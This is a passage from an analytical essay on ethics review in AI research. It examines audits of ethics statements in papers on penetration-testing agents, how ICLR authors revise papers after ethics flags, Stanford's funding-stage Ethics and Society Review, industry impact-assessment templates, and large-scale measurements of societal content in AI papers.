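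Like the 2020 survey of NeurIPS authors, these interviews cannot show how common each view is. The interviewers also told people to ignore feasibility when judging new proposals, which must have made the proposals look more attractive.

Happe and Cito audited what authors reported about ethics in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules. About 37% had a titled ethics section, another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere, and 31% did not discuss it.

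In 57% of papers, the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse their system, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders specific advice. Meanwhile, 91% described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running it on an isolated network. Happe and Cito conclude that the safeguards mostly protect the laboratory rather than the public. Some authors may have withheld code for safety reasons without saying so, in which case the 15% figure is too low.

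Among authors who acknowledged misuse, 52% offered defenders some countermeasure, even if only general advice, compared with 9% of those who did not acknowledge it. For concrete countermeasures, the shares were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Even the clearer result does not show that writing about misuse led authors to offer advice, because a careful team would probably do both.

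Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close this gap, since authors can satisfy most of them by documenting who might be harmed. They want conferences to ask instead which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much of it the authors accept. USENIX Security already asks for something similar. Repeating the audit on papers submitted under its rules would show whether authors now take more precautions or only list more remaining risks.

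## ICLR: what authors change after an ethics flag

Happe and Cito had only one version of each security paper, so they could not see whether criticism had changed anything. Answering that question requires the paper before the criticism, the criticism itself, and whatever the authors published afterwards. Of the three big machine learning conferences, only ICLR makes both the earlier version and the criticism public for every rejected paper.

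### A public record of rejected work

ICLR reviews papers on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews. After decisions, ICLR names the authors and releases every submission. Under its 2027 author guidelines, papers that authors withdraw after the deadline also stay online, and nobody can delete them.

ICLR requires no text on ethics, but authors may add an ethics statement of up to one page before the references. The statement does not count toward the page limit. Suggested topics include human subjects, dataset releases, harmful applications, bias, privacy and conflicts of interest.

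However, every author must acknowledge ICLR's code of ethics, which dates from 2020. The code requires researchers who cause unintended harm to "undo or mitigate the harm as much as possible", which, taken literally, requires more than a paragraph admitting that a harm exists. ICLR can at any point reject work that violates the code.

### How a flagged paper is screened

Under ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, reviewers report whether each paper may violate the code of ethics and, if so, why. Their flags fall into six categories, including harmful applications; fairness and discrimination; responsible research practice; and privacy, security and safety. The area chair then gathers evidence and makes a recommendation, which ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* describe as non-binding. The program chairs and an ethics board can take the matter further.

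*Ethics Review Process for ICLR 2023* describes how the conference dealt with 190 flagged papers. Five program chairs first sorted the papers. They kept those that raised policy matters such as plagiarism, those on possibly biased models that involved no deployment or immediate harm, and studies of human subjects without obvious risks. If authors seemed to have no right to use their data, the senior chairs and ICLR's lawyers took over. The ethics committee received the remaining papers, such as those with offensive language, and discussed at least 20 in detail.

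ICLR accepted five papers that year on condition that the authors address the committee's concerns. It either accepted the other flagged papers after a clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so it apparently rejected none on ethical grounds alone.

The chairs prioritized papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 for ethics review. A paper with a lower score could be flagged without an ethics specialist reading it, unless the chairs were considering it for acceptance. Authors usually have to submit low-scoring papers elsewhere, so many who resubmit after a flag may have had only one reviewer's comment to guide them. Tracking these authors therefore tests the effect of the flag more than the effect of ethics review.

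According to an attendee's account in CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, the organisers reported that many ethics concerns had arrived with "no details". When they sorted the concerns, the largest group, with 38 cases, was about the legality of data. Some flags had no real cause, and language models had written some of the ethics reviews.

### Tracing 446 papers

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues published the first study to follow flagged papers after rejection. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the submissions. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

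Authors often change a paper's title, abstract, co-authors or scope, so matching titles would not have been enough to find later versions. The team searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, for variants of each title together with the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search returned 6,618 candidates, which software ranked by similarity to the original. The team kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and judged that 446 pairs were versions of the same project.

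For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. They counted consent, oversight, and access to or release of data and models as "procedures", and data, models, evaluations and experimental design as "methods".

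| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

The study's headline figure of 83% combines the first two rows, 370 of 446 papers. In the other 76 papers (17%), the authors had changed the research in ways relevant to the concern. Some had added safety evaluations, leakage checks or new annotation procedures. Others had introduced consent or institutional board review, removed identifying information, or changed who could obtain the data.

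### Changed reports and changed research

About a third of the authors changed only their reporting, and about a sixth changed the research itself, though the flags may not have caused these changes. The headline groups the authors who revised only their text with those who did nothing about the concern. The same data would support a headline that just over half of the authors made some relevant change.

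Whether a change of wording is enough depends on the problem. Narrowing the claim may be enough when authors say a system is fair to everyone after testing it on one group, but adding a paragraph about privacy doesn't help people whose medical records were published without consent. Nishi and colleagues don't say how many of the flags came with a request to change the research. At NeurIPS 2021, most ethics reviews recommended adding text. If ICLR's reviewers made similar requests, some of the 153 authors did everything they were asked.

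The 217 papers without an observable change are also a mixture, because a flag does not prove there is a problem. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers that over-flagging can delay valuable research. In the 2022 datasets track at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers confirmed an issue in only 31 of 81 flagged papers. If ICLR's flags were no more reliable, about 170 of the 446 papers would have had a real problem, and 76 changes would look like a fairly good response. This is only an illustration, since the rate comes from another conference, but it shows that the interpretation of those 76 changes depends heavily on how accurate the flags were, which the study did not assess.

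### Concessions that disappear

To understand the authors' reasons, the team read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of responses. The research had apparently changed in 11 papers and had not changed in eight. In the other six, the relevant practice existed before the flag.

Authors often answered ethics criticism at length during the discussion and made partial concessions, but left those concessions out of the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to the reviewers' influence over the outcome. During the discussion, a reviewer can still raise the score, so conceding a point may help. After a rejection, those reviewers no longer have a say, and the next panel may not raise the concern.

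Authors have reason to please reviewers in their rebuttals, the formal replies to reviews. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) estimates that rebuttals influence the outcome for roughly one in five top papers. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), ICLR accepted more than 55% of papers whose scores rose after the rebuttal in 2024 and 2025, compared with at most 12.4% of those whose scores stayed the same. Good papers are more likely to win reviewers over anyway, so concessions don't explain the whole gap.

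However, authors break promises unrelated to ethics too, including in accepted papers. *AI for Auto-Research* also describes an audit of ICLR 2025, in which authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal and left about a quarter unfulfilled in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common omissions. Nishi and colleagues do not count how many concessions were dropped in their 25 cases, so it is unclear whether authors abandon ethical promises more often than technical ones.

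Lack of space may explain some of the losses. ICLR's current rules give authors a tenth page during the discussion, while NeurIPS allows nine. Anyone who resubmits a ten-page ICLR paper to NeurIPS has to cut something, and a passage written to satisfy one earlier reviewer is an obvious candidate.

The explanation also fits the 2026 conference less well. In November 2025 somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and leaked reviewers' identities. According to ICLR's response to the incident, the organisers froze the discussion, restored the reviews to their original state and gave each paper a new area chair. A concession could still impress the new chair, who read the discussion, but it no longer led to a higher score. The 2026 conference accounts for 44% of the flagged submissions in the study.

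In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author in that position could reasonably conclude that the ethical concern had not led to the paper's rejection, and spend the following months on the experiments the other reviewers wanted.

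### Three interviews

The team invited 25 researchers to talk about their revisions, and three agreed. The team left possible reasons for revising out of the invitation to avoid influencing the answers.

The first participant described the resubmissions as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics. This participant thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers" and complained that reviewers repeated objections to text the authors had already revised. The third participant had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

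The second called some of the concerns "fair points" but considered the central criticism "really about my presentation". The authors cut the part that reviewers had focused on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This author sees peer review as an "editorial process" and thinks reviewers in computer science have a great deal of power over "what stories get seen".

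Nishi and colleagues call this behaviour "filtering", meaning that authors adapt a paper to get it published without treating the criticism as a reason to redirect the research. The first and third interviews fit this description well. The second is harder to classify, because collecting annotations from 5,000 people is substantial new research, however the author describes it. Three interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and those who felt strongly about their rejection may have been the most willing to talk.

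### Missing papers and a missing comparison

The study could not find later versions of 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Some authors may have dropped their projects because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found later versions of about 29% of all rejected ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, compared with 24% of the flagged papers in this study. The comparison is too rough to show that flags make authors give up, because the two studies searched in different ways, Huang's software matched fewer papers from recent years, and authors whom ICLR rejected in early 2026 had only months to publish again.

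The search may also have missed some of the authors who changed their papers most, because it ranked candidates by how closely their titles, authors and abstracts resembled the original. A team that rebuilt its project in response to a flag would have been harder to find than one that changed nothing. For both reasons, 17% could understate the effect of flags.

The lack of an unflagged comparison group could have the opposite effect. Authors improve papers between submissions for many reasons, and some would have added a safety evaluation or obtained ethics approval without a flag. If 10% of similar unflagged papers had changed in these ways, flags would explain only seven of the 17 percentage points.

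A comparison group would be fairly easy to find because reviewers flag papers inconsistently. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees that reviewed the same papers flagged mostly different ones. ICLR must therefore have many rejected papers that raise the same concerns as flagged ones but by chance were not flagged. Researchers could pair flagged and unflagged papers by topic, year and score, and have coders compare the versions of each paper without knowing which papers had been flagged.

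The number of flags grew from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but submissions also grew, from 3,422 by Huang's count to 19,525 according to ICLR (2026). The share with a flag therefore rose only from about 3.1% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become more alert to ethics, or large language models may have given them more to worry about. The reviews have also changed. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an estimate that 21% of the 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. Nishi and colleagues do not break down their results by year, so it is unknown whether authors now respond to flags more or less than they did in 2022.

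### Should a flag follow the paper?

Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper to another conference. Authors would confidentially give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern afresh, and the new conference would not have to follow the earlier verdict. Technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or where it took place.

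This would directly address the loss of leverage, because authors would expect someone to ask about the concern again. The outcome would also depend less on whether a new panel notices the problem.

Many people fear that reviewers mark down a paper once they know another conference has rejected it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) names this resubmission bias in its full title as a concern among machine learning researchers. Keeping the disclosure from technical reviewers is a sensible but imperfect protection, since anyone can look up a rejected ICLR paper and read its reviews.

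Unfounded flags are a bigger problem. Authors would have to defend themselves at every later conference because of one reviewer's mistake or a sentence from a language model. Carrying over every flag would also create a lot of work. At the study's overall rate, about 800 of the papers flagged in 2026 were not accepted, whereas the ICLR committee discussed at least 20 in detail in 2023. A better rule would carry over only flags that an ethics chair had examined and found serious. This would spare authors and reviewers most of the trouble, but ICLR would also have to screen weak papers, which it did not prioritize in 2023.

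Enforcement would be uneven. A conference could check ICLR's public reviews for earlier flags, but it would have to rely on what authors said about a rejection from NeurIPS or ICML unless the conferences shared their records. Authors could also learn to write a stock sentence disputing the concern. The form would be harder to complete without changing the work if it asked which method or procedure had changed and where the paper described the change.

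Most authors would encounter even a well-run disclosure system after collecting their data and finishing their experiments. Nishi and colleagues therefore also propose an ethics submission before the full paper, when authors can still change their study design.

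## Asking earlier: Stanford's funding review and support inside companies

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) proposed asking earlier before Nishi and colleagues did. They argued in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that conference statements come after researchers have chosen their data, models and evaluation methods. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 industry researchers, and 16 said they start thinking about an impact statement only when the paper deadline is close. By then they can still add a warning or hold back some code, but it is usually too late to collect different data. The weakness of an early statement is that researchers do not yet know exactly what the project will produce, though they can still change it.

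### Stanford's condition on grants

Since 2020, researchers at Stanford University who apply for certain grants have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. The first funder to take part was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research within the university. Bernstein and colleagues tied the review to grants because researchers often seek funding, whereas most AI research at Stanford doesn't go through an institutional review board.

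Applicants add a statement of about one page to their proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, recommends dealing with each risk in three steps. Applicants describe the risk, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how they will apply that principle in their design. For example, an employer might use a new sensing algorithm to spy on staff. The principle could be that people should control any system that senses them, and the team could commit to running the algorithm on the user's device and keeping the data there. The organisers began asking for remedies because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

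HAI first judges scientific merit and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different discipline, such as philosophy or anthropology. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decide which applicants must reply. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. If the panel and the applicants cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

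In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (39% of the total) to respond to its comments. Three of the seed-grant teams needed more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One of the large teams wanted to build AI tutors for schools and had written that these would help teachers have more impact. The panel asked which features would prevent schools from using the tutors to replace teachers, raising the issue of job losses, which NLP ethics sections hardly ever mentioned. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those least likely to drop out. In response, the team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, testing them with diverse groups and consulting experts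 on educational equity.

Another team, which was developing a stress sensor for workplaces, had promised only to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. The team explained how it would protect its data but not what would happen once a company sold the sensor. To address this, it promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in all its papers, and the panel accepted. Even a review at the funding stage can therefore end with a promise to write something, although this team still had time to build the features it would describe.

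### What the researchers said it changed

For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised at least one issue the applicants had left out. Applicants had most often discussed unrepresentative data or users, while panellists most often added harms to particular groups. These findings come from coding the documents, and a second coder who checked a subset agreed closely with the first. It is harder to establish whether the applicants then acted on the panel's concerns.

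Twenty-six people from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey, and 15 of them (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their research, though five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat". The share was 67% among the six people whom the panel had asked to respond to its comments and 55% among the other 20. Writing the statement and reading the comments may therefore account for much of the influence, but a group of six is too small for a firm comparison.

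In the interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One was reorganising a project on well-being in buildings to centre on privacy, and another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six expected the review to affect their projects later, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher might have made a change, but the panel's concern was about data the team had already collected, so even a review before funding came too late.

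Four out of 16 is 25%, compared with the 17% of flagged ICLR papers whose authors changed the research. But the Stanford researchers described their own conduct, while outsiders judged the ICLR papers, so the difference does not show that early review works better.

Bernstein and colleagues published their evaluation in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later in 2021. They acknowledge that they had no record of what researchers thought about ethics beforehand. A few participants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The results also come from one wealthy university, and the panel had eventually supported every project in the survey, so no respondent had lost a grant because of the review.

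This last point also affects the most favourable result, that all 26 respondents were willing to go through the review again. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, recalled in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about "red tape". About eight of the 26 would repeat the review only if a funder required it. One engineer described the last round of replies as "busy work" that was never going to change the research design. Others wanted more help, especially in judging how serious a risk was.

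The review has grown since then. In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US public funder, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. A much smaller share of the NeurIPS 2020 statements discussed bias, but the Stanford team also counted risks that panellists raised.

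The letter also describes a project in which researchers wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While writing their statement, they realised that somebody could use the tool to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger precautions, and they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, who had no adequate guidance to offer. The researchers then asked the Stanford team for more help, which led the team to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. In this case the statement led to action, but Stanford HAI gives no figures on how many researchers have kept their commitments. The organisers planned to ask for updates in the annual grant reports, which could supply that evidence.

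### Why researchers seldom ask themselves

One reason for early review is that researchers may not think about consequences without prompting. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities about this. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. All did applied research, and nine worked mainly in AI. All 20 considered unintended consequences important, but none routinely tried to anticipate them. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none.

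Most of the researchers, 18 in all, had seen their own work have unintended consequences after testing or release. Thirteen described how this had affected later decisions. One changed research topics after people on Reddit pointed out a problem with a project, and another spent nights repairing a public demonstration that had received more than a million hostile inputs. These researchers changed their work after seeing its consequences, but they rarely tried to imagine consequences in advance.

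Do and colleagues found several reasons for this:

- Some researchers left the matter to other people, or assumed that an institutional review board would catch any problem.
- Some thought that research with good intentions was unlikely to do harm.
- Many regarded their systems as prototypes that nobody would misuse.
- They had no established method for thinking about consequences, and often no training.
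- They were under pressure to publish quickly. One professor said that AI researchers can have a paper written within three months of starting a project.

Professors and students could also each leave responsibility for ethics to someone else. Several professors believed that students learned about ethics in their courses, while students relied on their advisers to notice problems. Relying on advisers sometimes worked. One student's adviser turned down an idea proposed at the start of the doctorate because of its possible harmful uses. Conference statistics don't include decisions like this because there is no paper.

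When asked what would help, participants suggested guidelines, checklists, examples of good papers and a record of past mistakes. They also wanted collaborators from different backgrounds and more workshops where they could discuss their projects. The requests for guidance deserve some scepticism, because none of the 20 participants reported using existing tools, such as sets of cards with questions about how people might misuse a technology. At Stanford, many researchers likewise asked for more materials, but the organisers suspected that they had spent little time on the existing ones.

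One request concerned publishers, because two researchers had discovered harmful consequences only after publication and found no practical way to add them to their papers. A conference could fix this with fairly little effort by letting authors attach a dated note to a paper in its archive.

Do and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated their concern, since few people want to tell an interviewer they do not care about harm. The sample also leaves out theorists and people at less research-intensive universities. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how common each attitude is, but the reasons participants gave are plausible and match what the Stanford team and Deng's team heard.

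### A template for company researchers

For researchers at companies, a statement in a paper may also come too late because colleagues can put the work into a product before the paper appears. Deng and colleagues interviewed someone who had written about the limitations of AI models that describe images for blind users, but a product team had already built the models into new features by the time the paper was published. Researchers often did not know whether or how their company would use their work, and several thought product teams should be responsible for the consequences.

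Some researchers were also reluctant to raise concerns. A junior researcher who worked on software for swapping faces in images had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse it, but said nothing because the manager was so excited about the project. Another participant said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising harms with their managers.

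The team developed a template to help such researchers assess projects still under way. They began with existing forms, including Microsoft's assessment for AI products and others from the British health service and the US and Canadian governments. The 25 researchers worked through drafts with one of their own published papers in mind, and 16 specialists in impact assessment and responsible computing criticised the drafts. The seventh version had 16 questions in four sections, covering the project's background, intended uses, potential impact and plans for reducing harm.

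In the sessions, researchers kept jumping between the people affected and the harms they might suffer, so the template lets them answer those questions in any order and return to them later. All but two of the 25 had confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants, so the team added an introductory video that explains the difference. The template also distinguishes between harms caused by intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse, because some people had thought only of malicious users.

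Fifteen research interns at one large US technology company, most of them doctoral students, then tried the template for a week on their current projects. Four were at an early stage, eight were doing the research and three were preparing to publish. On average, they spent about 80 minutes on the template and wrote around 800 words. That is nearly five times the length of the average NeurIPS 2020 statement, though their answers also covered the project's background and remedies.

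Most interns said the template had widened the range of impacts they considered. One who was building technology for blind people had expected no negative impact, then found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. Another began to think about how a system might affect job applicants from minorities. On a scale from 1 to 5, the interns gave the template an average of 4.07 for helping them identify negative impacts but only 3.67 for helping them prepare remedies.

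These results are again self-reported. Deng and colleagues did not analyse what the interns wrote, because that would have revealed unpublished projects, and they had no comparison group. It is therefore unknown how many new harms the interns named or whether the planned changes took place. Participants also received a $50 gift card, and company staff who don't receive one may be less patient with the template. All 15 would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. About half did not find its length suitable. One theorist finished in 25 minutes and thought most of the impact questions did not apply, which is similar to how theorists have reacted to conference statements.

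One specialist said that the quality of assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. But an intern or new employee who is afraid of spoiling a manager's mood may be less frank if the manager will read the assessment. A reader from outside the team's chain of command, like Stanford's panellists, would avoid some of this problem.

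### The cost, and why conferences cannot copy it

Early assessment does not take researchers much more time than a conference statement. The interns' 80 minutes is within the range that most authors reported in the 2020 survey of NeurIPS submitters. Reading and answering what researchers write takes more work. Stanford needs at least two panellists for each proposal, plus a panel meeting and chairs to handle the correspondence. Two such readers for each submission to ACL Rolling Review's May 2026 round would have had to write more than 34,000 assessments in total.

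Funders can review large numbers of proposals if they have paid staff. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme ran an ethics check on every proposal under consideration for funding. At the European Research Council, staff first set aside the proposals that raised no immediate issues, and at least two outside experts screened the rest. Bernstein and colleagues think a similar first stage at Stanford could halve the number of proposals professors have to read. In its letter, Stanford HAI advised the NSF to add one or two reviewers to existing panels, which it thought might take less time than setting up a separate process.

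Conferences could perhaps raise the money for staff, but they would still lack a funder's leverage. A funder can withhold a grant until the team changes its plan, and can ask a year later whether the team has kept its promises. A conference receives finished work, so even a separate ethics committee, one of the options in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), judges a paper after the researchers have spent the money and collected the data. Researchers who dislike the committee's conditions can publish elsewhere.

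Asking for an ethics plan before the full paper, as Nishi and colleagues suggest, would deal with some of this. But researchers may not yet know which conference they will submit to, and they would have to show unpublished ideas to people who might be competitors. Some company researchers refused to test Deng's template because they feared someone would publish their idea first. Researchers can more easily trust a university panel with unpublished ideas than a committee drawn from the whole field.

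A funder's leverage has limits too. Stanford's researchers can look for money elsewhere, as Bernstein and colleagues note when arguing that the review does not threaten academic freedom. Company laboratories do not depend on university grants. A single grant may also support several papers that nobody had thought of when the team applied. In some cases, the funder may want the use that worries other people. Do and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and who said that this was "kind of why they were funding us".

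Conferences reach many of the projects that a grant review misses, and they control publication, which researchers want almost as much as money. Do and colleagues suggest that conferences publish reports on projects that researchers changed or cancelled after discovering a harm. At present, a team that has spent six months on a dangerous idea usually gets a publication if it continues and adds a paragraph about the danger, but not if it abandons the idea.

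## Whether AI papers as a whole say more about society

Conferences ask for societal considerations in particular places, such as an ethics section or a checklist. Researchers who have made a habit of considering consequences would probably also mention them elsewhere, for example in the introduction, where they explain why the work matters. More discussion there would be better evidence of a change in habits, because most conferences don't ask for it.

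### What influential papers said before the rules

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline from before NeurIPS required impact statements. It covers the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and graded each paper on how well it connected the work to a need in society and how much it discussed negative consequences.

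| Grade | Societal need | Negative potential |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68% | 98% |
| Mentioned without justification or discussion | 17% | 1% |
| Somewhat justified, or discussed | 11% | 1% |
| Rigorously justified, or discussed in a way that deepens understanding | 4% | 0% |

The grading was generous, since a discussion could get the top grade for being as detailed as a typical technical discussion, even if the readers found it unconvincing. Two people independently graded 40% of the papers and agreed substantially, with kappa values (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative potential.

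Authors were 16 times as likely to mention a need as a possible harm. This supports the complaint in the 2018 proposal that authors left out harms. They wrote mostly about other things, citing performance as a merit in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned justice or autonomy.

These papers are not typical of the field, because Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers to show what the community rewards. Researchers tend to cite methods they can reuse, so the sample probably contains more general techniques, and fewer systems for hospitals or schools, than a random one would. Even in a random sample, two papers out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The team also left comparisons between the years to later research, so the baseline does not show whether authors were already writing more about society before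 2020.

### More than 100,000 papers from 2014 to 2024

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) covers a much larger set of papers and a period that includes the new rules. The set contains 101,919 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before publication. The papers come from four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society.

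To find societal content, the team trained a classifier, software that sorts sentences into categories. Two research assistants labelled 1,002 sentences as societal or not, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The team trained the classifier on four-fifths of these sentences, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. The team then ran it on the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each paper.

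A sentence counted as societal if it mentioned an ethical value, such as fairness, privacy or safety, or a public issue, such as misinformation, unemployment or climate change. The assistants were told to apply a low threshold, so even using political tweets as data was enough. "Bias" counted only if it concerned people, because the word also has a purely statistical meaning.

Markus and colleagues report that the share of societal content fluctuated over the eleven years "without clear temporal trends". They give no yearly totals, so readers can't check whether the share changed in 2020, when the first rules appeared, or after the release of ChatGPT. They also used a language model to extract each paper's main research question, and the classifier marked 12% of these questions as societal.

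Readers can easily miss that the paper found no trend, because its conclusion refers to "the growth in societal orientation" and suggests that impact statements may be one cause. The growth it documents is in the share of societal content that comes from teams of only computer scientists.

### Why a larger share is not a larger total

The researchers classified authors by the subjects of their earlier publications. The next table shows how much of a typical paper each kind of author team devoted to society, and how much of the field's societal content each kind produced. In the last two columns, the figures for the remaining teams are calculated from the other figures.

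| Team | Societal sentences in an average paper | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share of all societal sentences, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 7.8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars | 20.9% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Other mixed teams | 12.5% to 13.2% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

Computer scientists' share of societal sentences can rise even if they write no more of them than before. Suppose the field produces 1,000 societal sentences in one year, of which computer scientists write 490. If they write 490 again in a later year while everyone else's output falls from 510 to 198, their share rises from 49% to 71%, even though the total falls by almost a third.

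In the actual data, the share from computer scientists rose by 22.2 percentage points, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell by 21.9. Those teams also wrote a shrinking proportion of the papers, which would reduce their share even if each of their papers said as much about society as before.

Computer scientists may still have changed how they write. Markus and colleagues found no significant change in the proportion of papers by computer scientists alone. If that proportion was constant and the overall level of societal content was the same in 2014 and 2024, the level must have risen by about 45% in computer scientists' papers and fallen in papers by other teams. The 45% is only an illustration, because the overall level fluctuated and the two years can't be compared without yearly figures.

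The team suggests conference rules as one possible reason for such a change. Other possible reasons are a shift from basic methods to applications, which large language models have made easier, and the growth of computational social science, whose researchers may count as computer scientists because of where they publish. Team composition also seems to matter. Papers by teams with social scientists or humanities scholars contained 5.6 percentage points more societal content than papers by computer scientists alone, after adjusting for year, subfield, team size and paper length. The unadjusted gap was 13.1 points.

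### Figures that contradict each other

The September 2025 version of the study also has inconsistent figures for societal content. The text gives the societal share of all sentences as 26%, but the averages for the four kinds of team range from 7.8% to 20.9%. The overall figure would normally fall within that range. It could be higher if the longest papers had the most societal content, but the study found that longer papers had slightly less. The true figure is probably well below 26%.

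The text also says that interdisciplinary teams consistently made up about 75% of the total, but a figure caption says that teams of computer scientists were the majority every year. The caption is almost certainly right. If computer scientists had written only a quarter of the papers, and papers were of similar length, they would have written about a sixth of the societal sentences, given their low average. That is far less than the reported half or more.

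The classifier is also less reliable on ordinary papers than its accuracy suggests. The team had picked half of the labelled sentences because they contained words such as "fairness" or "privacy", so societal sentences were much more common among them than in ordinary papers. If the classifier catches 94% of societal sentences and wrongly flags 6% of technical ones, about three-quarters of the sentences it flagged in computer scientists' papers would be mistakes, because technical sentences far outnumber societal ones.

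The real error rate may be lower, but many of the flagged sentences were doubtful. When the team counted only sentences the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be societal, instead of 50%, the average for computer scientists fell from 7.7% to 4.3%. Mixed teams still wrote more about society than computer scientists, so that comparison seems fairly reliable. A steady error rate could hide a trend over time but would not create one.

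### What the classifier could not see

The study's biggest limitation here is that it did not run its classifier on the ethics sections, limitations sections and separate impact statements that conferences introduced. The number of NLP papers with an ethics section could therefore grow, as it did after 2021, without affecting the result. If authors moved a sentence about misuse from the conclusion to an ethics section, the study would record a decline.

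The classifier's input was also missing many of the other sections, because the software failed to extract an abstract from 86% of the papers, an introduction from 18% and a conclusion from 35%. For most papers, the result depends mainly on the introduction, where authors promote their work, so discussions of harm near the end may be underrepresented. The team also did not collect papers from arXiv's machine learning category, which covers much of the research at NeurIPS and ICML.

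The measure's most important limitation is that it does not distinguish benefits from harms. The instructions include "This tool could support mental health monitoring" as an example of a clearly societal sentence, although it describes only a benefit. Medical imaging was among the most frequent societal topics, and a paper on detecting tumours can score highly without mentioning any harm. Of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, 32% mentioned a need and 2% a possible harm. If the share mentioning a possible harm doubled to 4%, a measure that combined the two would hardly change.

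*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It searched 226,600 computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words associated with ten values, and seven of these values became more common in AI-related fields. The ten values include ethics and societal implications, but also performance, novelty and efficiency. The published text does not say which seven rose, so ethics and societal implications may both be missing from them. Since so many values rose together, authors may have become more explicit about the merits of their work in general.

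### Harm in papers about ethics and safety

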